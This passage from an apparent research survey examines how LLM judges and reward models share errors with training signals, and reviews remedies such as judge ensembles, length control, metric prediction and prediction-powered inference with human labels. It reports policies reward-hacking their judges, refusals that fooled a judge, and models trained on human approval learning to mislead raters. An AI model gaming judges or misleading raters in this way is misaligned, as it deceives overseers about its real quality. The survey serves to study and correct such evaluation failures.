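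Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, show what can happen without a separate judge. They trained search agents with a reward model that checks whether an agent's reasoning uses the documents it has found, and measured the results with the same reward model. A program separately checked whether the final answers were correct:

| Training reward | Reward model's score | Correct answers |
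|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.608 | 43.1% |
| Reward model added from the start | 0.766 | 43.3% |
| Reward model added later | 0.697 | 44.7% |

Adding the reward model's score from the start gave clearly the best results by that score, but hardly improved the answers. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a form of reward hacking. Accuracy is an imperfect check, because an agent can reason well and still answer incorrectly, but it improved more when the reward model's score rose less.

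### How independent were the judges?

This table rates the evaluation judges by their known links to the training signal, which include shared rubrics as well as the shared labels and model families discussed earlier:

| Study | Evaluation judge | Remaining link | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, main results | Qwen3-32B | Same family as the training judge | Low |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Same developer as the model that labelled the training judge's data | Moderate |
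| Lumer and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Same scoring criteria | Fairly high |
| Lv and colleagues, regrading | GPT-4.1, Gemini and a writing critic | Also grade with criteria or rubrics | Fairly high |
| Yan and colleagues | Gemini-3-Flash | None obvious | High |
| Bansal and colleagues | OpenCompass judge and Mistral-7B | None obvious, and the policy did not write the graded text | High |

These ratings describe only the design of the studies. None of the studies measured the actual error correlation, and even judges with no obvious link may have learned from much of the same internet text.

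A judge that played no part in training may still use the same rubric as the training judge, which is easy to overlook. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on one judge's scores and regrades the responses with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, counting a criterion as met only if all three judge it met. The training judge and the panel use the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores comes from the judging itself. But if a rubric leaves out something important, such as readability, the panel's scores won't reflect it either. The paper treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth. The panel's members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another in related benchmarks.

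### How much the choice of training judge matters

How much a model gains from training can depend on which learned judge is used. *Judging the Judges*, a study of rubric rewards that shares its title with the markdown study described earlier, trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model separately with five judges, keeping the rubrics and training method the same. The untrained model scored 0.257 on the English part of HealthBench, and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339. The gap between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst one.

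On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with fixed answers, scores ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%. But when the researchers retested single policies with the answer choices in ten different orders, the range narrowed to 36.1%–38.4%, compared with 37.0% before training. Most of the apparent effect on science questions may therefore have been noise.

The training judge also affected response length. On a subset of HealthBench with a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, 97% of responses from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 4,000 characters, compared with 4% before training. The policy scored 0.208 under this limit, below the untrained model's 0.266, although it had outscored the untrained model under a much looser limit.

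GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench responses and was also one of the training judges. The researchers therefore regraded the same responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, which is from a different family:

| Training judge | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
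| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |

Scores under GLM fell the most for the two policies trained with GPT judges, as one would expect if GPT-4o-mini shared errors with their training judges. GPT-4o-mini scored the policy trained with its own judgments slightly above the one trained with DeepSeek's, but GLM scored the DeepSeek-trained policy more than two points higher. Assuming GLM would lower the untrained model's score by only as much as it lowered the DeepSeek-trained policy's, inflation would account for roughly 30% of the gain that GPT-4o-mini measured for the policy trained with its judgments.

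Training judges can differ even more when policies act on a computer. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained agents to use applications and compared three reward models, including its own. A program also checked whether each task was really complete. These are the increases in pass rate over 75 training steps, in percentage points:

| Training judge | Increase according to the judge | Increase according to the program |
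|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 |

Training with CUAJudge produced more than twice as much improvement as training with SeekJudge when each judge scored its own results, but only about half as much when the program scored them. The program did not confirm five-sixths of the increase CUAJudge reported, compared with about a third for each of the other judges.

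More accurate judges may be harder to exploit. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies in 12 combinations of policy and judge. In all 11 combinations with acceptance records, the judge accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy on held-out questions never rose by more than 0.04. The policies exploited a judge less the better it was at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a rank correlation of −0.69. With only 12 combinations, the true figure could be anywhere from −0.94 to −0.14. Judge errors don't explain all of the lack of improvement, because one of the policies showed no clear gain even when the researchers rewarded it for answers that were actually correct.

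### Combining several judges

Researchers have also tried to make the training signal harder to exploit by combining several judges. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared a single reward model with three ways of combining several: taking the average score, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagree. In best-of-n sampling, the last two methods prevented overoptimization, as measured by the gold score, while plain averaging failed when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the same two methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

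*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked consistently better when each member was pretrained separately, on different text, than when the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Separate pretraining takes far more compute, though, and neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking, because the members still shared their preference data.

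The formula for the variance of an average shows why shared errors limit an ensemble. If *k* judges each have an error variance of σ_e², and any two have an error correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is:

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

More judges shrink the second term but not the first. With a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges can reduce the variance by more than half. In the earlier best-of-16 example, where quality and error both had a standard deviation of 1, the effect would be:

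| Judges averaged | Error correlation | Reported gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.93 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.44 |

Averaging therefore improves the selected responses and reduces the inflation, but when the judges are correlated, most of the benefit comes from the first few.

Averaging a good judge's scores with a weaker judge's can also produce a worse policy than using the good judge alone. In *Judging the Judges*, the policy trained on the average of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores got 0.307 on HealthBench, while the policies trained on each judge alone got 0.296 and 0.338. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of training responses on which the two judges disagreed most. The best ensemble combined DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to the more confident judge and also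 ignored responses on which the two strongly disagreed. The policy trained on it scored 0.364 and still ranked first when GLM graded the responses.

These gains are less certain than they look, because the results were very sensitive to the cutoff for disagreement. On a 1,000-prompt subset, the Gemini and DeepSeek ensemble scored 0.314 with no responses ignored, 0.273 with 2% ignored and 0.330 with 5% ignored. There is no obvious reason why ignoring a few doubtful responses would lower the score when ignoring a few more raises it, so chance differences between training runs may be about as large as the reported gains.

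Disagreement between judges also reveals only the errors specific to individual judges, not errors they all share, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. In the formula above, the expected variance between the judges' scores for a response is σ_e²(1 − ρ), which falls to zero as their errors become identical. A penalty for disagreement can then push a policy towards responses that every judge overrates. For example, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 might have disagreed little in an ensemble about the refusals found by Liu and colleagues, since both judges had rewarded them.

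## How can an evaluation be made less circular, and what does each remedy leave uncorrected?

The cheapest remedies need no new human ratings, but they don't correct most of the error that judges share. Stronger remedies require people to rate at least some of the outputs.

### Disclosing every judge

A team can start by listing every judge that influenced the model at any stage. Readers can't check for circularity if a paper names only its evaluation judge.

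The disclosure table below is for an invented study in which a team trains an assistant to answer questions about tenancy law. The model families, Cedar and Birch, are also invented, and Cedar-70B is the evaluation judge.

| Step | Who or what did it | Dependence on the evaluation judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote answers for supervised fine-tuning | Cedar-70B | Direct: same model |
| Labelled the preference pairs | Crowdworkers (5,000 pairs) and Cedar-8B (45,000 pairs) | Same family for 90% of pairs |
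| Gave rewards | A reward model built on Birch-8B and trained on those pairs | Indirect: through the labels |
| Chose the checkpoint | Cedar-70B, from 12 candidates | Direct: same model |
| Graded the final model | Cedar-70B, on 2,000 new questions | – |
| Checked the grades | Two lawyers, on 200 of the final model's answers | None |

Without the table, the team could truthfully write that its reward model and its evaluation judge came from different families, which would be misleading because the reward model learned mostly from Cedar's labels. The team can also use the table to choose a better judge. Grading with a Birch model would remove both direct links, but the reward model was built on Birch, so a judge from a third family would be safer.

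Some papers already disclose much of this. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) has a table listing each run's data, sample, judge and scoring method, and whether the researchers had committed to the analysis in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) explains that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code directories. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so the paper's agreement figures mostly measure agreement with a model. It also says that every agent and judge came from one model family, so its findings may not apply to other families.

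Disclosure doesn't correct any scores, and a team can disclose only the links it knows about. But other remedies depend on disclosure. For example, Dietz and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote of several LLM judges and leaving out any judge related to the system under test. Identifying related judges requires knowing how the system was made.

### Controlling for length

If researchers know that a judge has a bias, they can try to remove its effect from the win rate. AlpacaEval 2.0 does this for length by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences from the model being tested, the difference in length between the two responses and the difficulty of the instruction. The regression then estimates the win rate that the judge's preferences would produce if the responses were equally long.

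Suppose a judge prefers a policy's response with 70% probability, or log odds of 0.85. If the regression attributes 0.45 of this to length, the remaining 0.40 corresponds to a win rate of 60%.

The correction assumes that people don't value the extra length, which is sometimes wrong. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested such a correction on summaries from SummEval, where longer summaries tended to have higher human scores. The correction lowered the judge's success rate at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. On Nectar, a collection of chat answers, the rate fell from 0.58 to 0.52, although the reference ranking came from GPT-4, which may itself favour detail. The paper concludes that the correction helps only if the reference does not share the judge's preference for length. Researchers therefore need some human ratings to know whether to use it.

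Correcting for presentation can also hide real improvements. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) warns that some debiasing methods turn moderate differences in quality into ties.

Length control would do little about other biases, such as a judge's preference for headings, or about the refusals that fooled GPT-4.1 in experiments by Liu and colleagues. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) call correcting for known biases an important first step but think it infeasible to list and correct all of them.

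### Predicting a compromised metric from other metrics

MintAdjust, a method from Pombal and colleagues, does not require anyone to identify the bias. Suppose developers have used COMET to choose among translations, which inflates their system's COMET scores. MintAdjust learns how COMET normally relates to other metrics and uses this to replace the inflated scores:

1. The researchers take translations that COMET did not help to choose. They score them with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
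2. They train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
3. They score the affected system's translations with the four other metrics and use the forest's predictions in place of the COMET scores.

Pombal and colleagues tested this on 11 language pairs from WMT24, using the version of Tower-v2 that had selected its translations with COMET. They compared it with all the other systems, then with only the strongest ones (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The figures below measure how closely each metric matched people in which system it favoured and how confidently, with 1 as a perfect match:

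| Metric | All system pairs | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| MintAdjust | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |

MintAdjust came first in both columns, but its lead over uncorrected COMET was only 0.0001 for all pairs and 0.0071 for strong systems. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. More surprisingly, each of the other learned metrics did worse than COMET, even though COMET was the compromised one. Switching to a different metric, which is the usual advice, would not have helped here.

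A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656 for all pairs. This is more promising, but Pombal and colleagues compared many versions on the same test data, so the best result is probably somewhat too high. The test also covered only one translation system and one compromised metric.

Pombal and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that selecting with COMET also distorts the metrics MintAdjust uses as inputs. If COMET and the other metrics all overrate a certain phrasing, the forest will predict a high COMET score for it. The researchers hope that a varied set of metrics will dilute such biases, but checking whether it does requires human ratings.

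### Tasks with checkable answers

A program that compares an answer with a known solution has no learned preferences for a policy to exploit. Teams can therefore run tests in mathematics, coding or factual knowledge alongside the judge. Oh and colleagues found through such tests that policies with very high win rates had become worse.

A good result on such tests is less informative, because they don't cover open-ended tasks. A policy can keep its accuracy in mathematics while its advice becomes evasive or its prose padded. The tests can also be incomplete, since unit tests that miss a bug will pass code that contains it. If the same tests supplied the rewards in training, the policy may have learned to exploit these gaps, so the final evaluation needs different tests.

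### Forecasting human gains before training

For open-ended tasks, people have to rate some outputs, and they can do this before training begins. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) uses such ratings to forecast how much human-rated quality will rise as optimization against a judge increases. Its method, PACE, needs a set of outputs that at least two people have rated. The average rating can serve as the human standard for an outside judge. Alternatively, one person's ratings can be used as the judge's, and the other people's ratings as the standard.

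If *Q* is human-rated quality, *J* is the judge's score and *d* is the KL divergence from the original outputs, the forecast is:

$$\text{human gain}\approx A\sqrt{d}+Bd,\qquad A=\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,J)}{\sigma_J}$$

The first coefficient, *A*, is large when the judge's scores rise with the human ratings. The second, *B*, depends on the quality of the outputs that the judge scores far from its average, and on how skewed the judge's scores are. If *B* is negative, the gain starts to level off as optimization continues. With *A* = 0.8 and *B* = −0.5, for example, the forecast at a divergence of 0.10 is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 points on the rating scale. In the earlier *J* = *Q* + *e* model with normal distributions, *B* is zero.

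Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30% of the rated outputs and forecast the gain on the other 70%, repeating this with 50 random splits. They trained no model for this test. Instead, they gave more weight to outputs with higher judge scores and calculated how much the average human rating rose. These are the results at a divergence of 0.10, each on its own rating scale:

| Outputs and judge | Actual gain | Average error of forecast | Average error using *A* alone |
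|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, one person as judge | 0.2147 | 0.0174 | 0.0310 |
| News summaries, GPT-4o as judge | 0.0680 | 0.0118 | 0.0165 |
| Translations, one person as judge | 0.8524 | 0.0846 | 0.1298 |
| Stories, one person as judge | 0.3327 | 0.0148 | 0.0162 |

The forecasts were fairly accurate, with errors of 4 to 17% of the gain. Several standard curve-fitting methods did about as well on the same ratings, so the repeated ratings seem to matter more than this particular formula.

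The main weakness is that Choi and colleagues checked the forecasts mostly up to a divergence of 0.10, while choosing the better of two responses already gives about 0.19. A negative *B* means only that the gain is slowing, and the method can't locate where overoptimization begins, because that happens at much larger divergences.

Actual training was also harder to predict. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO and measured the gain with a second reward model instead of people. The gain was 0.021, about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence. The forecast's average error was 0.017, almost as large as the gain. PACE may help a team decide whether a judge is worth optimizing against gently, but it can't correct the score of a finished policy.

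### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

To correct that score, people have to rate the finished policy's own outputs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that most evaluations either treat a judge's verdicts as true or adjust them with rules of thumb, such as combining several prompts. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in 2023, instead estimates the judge's average error from a small sample of human ratings and removes it.

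Suppose a judge grades *N* outputs, and both the judge and people grade a separate random sample of *n* outputs. Let *J* be the judge's verdict and *H* the human one, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The corrected win rate is the judge's average on the large set plus the average difference between people and the judge on the small one:

$$\hat{w}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(H_k-J_k\right)$$

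For example, a judge might give a policy a win rate of 70% on 5,000 outputs. On 200 other outputs, the judge gives it 71% and people give it 60%. The judge's win rate is 11 points too high on those 200, so the corrected win rate for the policy is 70% minus 11 points, or 59%.

The uncertainty comes from both samples:

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H-J)}{n}}$$

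Suppose that people and the judge disagree on 17% of the 200 outputs, or 34 of them. To produce an 11-point gap, 28 of these must be wins only according to the judge and 6 must be wins only according to people. The variance of the difference is then 0.17 − 0.11² = 0.158, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. This gives a standard error of about 2.9 points:

| Method | Win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
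|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 outputs | 70% | 0.6 points | 68.7–71.3% |
| People alone, 200 outputs | 60% | 3.5 points | 53.2–66.8% |
| PPI, both samples | 59% | 2.9 points | 53.3–64.7% |

The judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is in the wrong place, and more judge verdicts would narrow it without moving it towards the human result. PPI gives about the same estimate as the human labels alone, with somewhat more precision. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 289 labels. At Banerjee and colleagues' estimated prices for assistant questions, those would cost about $376, compared with $313 for PPI's 200 human labels and 5,200 judge verdicts.

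Basic PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge is poor. A weighted version avoids this by relying less on the judge when its verdicts correlate weakly with people's. In the example, the best weight is about 0.67, which gives an estimate of 59.3% and a standard error of 2.7 points.

Tests in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) support the method. When the judge was substantially biased, the 90% intervals for win rates from weighted PPI contained the true value about 90% of the time, while none of the uncorrected intervals contained it.

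The labelled outputs must come from the tuned model, because the judge's average error changes with the policy. Suppose the team had saved money by reusing 200 labelled outputs from the reference policy, on which the judge gave a win rate of 52% and people gave 50%. The correction would have been 2 points instead of 11, and the team would have reported 68%, with a small standard error that would have made the result look reliable. Dorner and colleagues stress that a judge's bias can vary widely between models, so researchers have to estimate it again for each model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* leaves the case where labelled and test responses differ in style to future work.

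Every checkpoint or rival model that a team wants to compare therefore needs its own human labels. If the team uses these labels to choose among many checkpoints, it also needs new labels for the winner, because choosing the best scorer favours checkpoints whose first labels were better by chance.

The same problem affects whole research fields. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, by Dietz, argues that agreement with people validates a judge only for the kind of systems used in the check. Developers then build similar judges into their systems, often with real benefits, and the old validation no longer applies. Ensembles, hidden labels and varied prompts protect only temporarily, since developers can build those in too. Dietz therefore recommends collecting fresh human judgments in every evaluation cycle, because developers can train on old labels but not on ones that people have yet to give.

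### How many human labels can a judge save?

PPI removes a judge's average bias however large it is, but the number of labels it saves depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and people's. (Earlier, ρ was the correlation between two judges' errors.) For yes-or-no grades, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using a random sample of human labels can make each label worth more than

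$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. In the worked example, ρ² is 0.42, which gives a factor of 1.7. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the 200 human labels could be worth no more than about 345.

The paper's main result is that a judge no better than the model it grades can save at most half of the human labels. This is because ρ² is at most one half when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task. The actual saving may be much smaller. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate, with as many good answers failed as bad ones passed. Then only half of the answers the judge fails are really wrong, ρ² is about 0.20, and the judge saves about a fifth of the labels.

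Without correction, a judge weaker than the models it evaluates can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 84 right and 4 more, and model B gets the 84 right and 8 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers as mistakes because they differ from its own. When a model and the judge are both wrong, their answers match, so the judge marks the model's answer as correct. The judge gives model A a score of 96 and model B a score of 92, although the true scores are 88 and 92. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens in such cases.

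They also calculated the greatest possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench. The saving stayed below a factor of two except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased it slightly, bringing it just above two for one other model.

The limit is less strict when judging is easier than the task itself. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Such a judge may be realistic for narrow questions, such as whether a reply includes a required warning. Choosing which outputs people label, rather than sampling them all at random, may also help somewhat.

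Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured the savings for translation. For each pair of systems, they correlated the systems' difference in human scores with their difference in metric scores, segment by segment. The square of this correlation is roughly the share of human labels that the metric can save, and they averaged it over all pairs. On five of their six WMT data sets, the best metric would have saved 9 to 19% of the labels. BLEU would have saved at most 1.4% on four of them. These savings are well below the theoretical limit of one half, perhaps partly because no metric can predict the noise in human translation scores.

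The metric that ranks systems best may not save the most labels. For English to Chinese in 2023, a metric called Cometoid agreed best with people on whole systems by all four measures in the paper, but it came sixth for label savings, at 14.8%. CometKiwi came first, at 18.6%. PPI needs a metric that predicts people's scores for individual translations, and a metric can be accurate on average while misjudging many of them.

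When Gao, Sicilia and Shi used an LLM judge without human labels in these experiments, its 95% intervals contained the true difference between systems only about 30% of the time. With PPI, the figure was close to 95%, and the intervals were narrower than those from human labels alone. Having people rate the two systems on different inputs, rather than the same ones, increased the variance of the PPI estimate by 11 to 167% on average, depending on the data set.

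The standard PPI test can still be unreliable when the human sample is very small. In simulations with 20 human labels, it found a difference between two equally good systems up to 12.3% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which compares the result with those from many random reversals of the data.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with an alternative called DSL on four sets of short texts. On average, both came closer to the reference result than a small number of expert labels did alone. DSL did better than PPI on average but was less consistent. Contextual calibration, which reduced bias in the tests by Li and colleagues, also learns from labelled cases but corrects individual verdicts.

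### Human labels as the reference

All these corrections move a judge's score towards the human labels, so they also reproduce any faults in those labels. If the team wants to know how often a randomly chosen rater would prefer the policy, random disagreement between raters makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. But if most raters reward a confident tone regardless of accuracy, a policy that sounds more confident will still get a higher corrected win rate, even if it is no more accurate.

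The result also depends on who the raters are. SummEval's experts and crowdworkers disagreed so much about the summaries that correcting a judge with one group's labels could give a very different result from correcting it with the other's. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to crowdworkers as well as LLM judges, so a team could treat cheap crowd labels as the judge and correct them with a small number of expert labels, though the same limit on savings would apply.

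Human evaluations are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess language models on executive decisions, notes that another group of evaluators would have given different numbers. Newer models become harder to add over time, as the researchers lose access to the original experts. To compare this year's model with last year's, a team should therefore have the same people rate outputs from both, without knowing which is which.

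The raters should not see the judge's verdict either. Dietz and colleagues describe a "rubber-stamp effect", in which people trust an LLM's labels and stop checking them. Labels collected this way would agree with the judge too often, and PPI would underestimate the judge's error.

A team that uses human judges can reduce circularity by recruiting raters who did not help train the model and giving them independently written instructions. Even then, models trained on human approval can learn to mislead raters, as Wen and colleagues reported in 2024.
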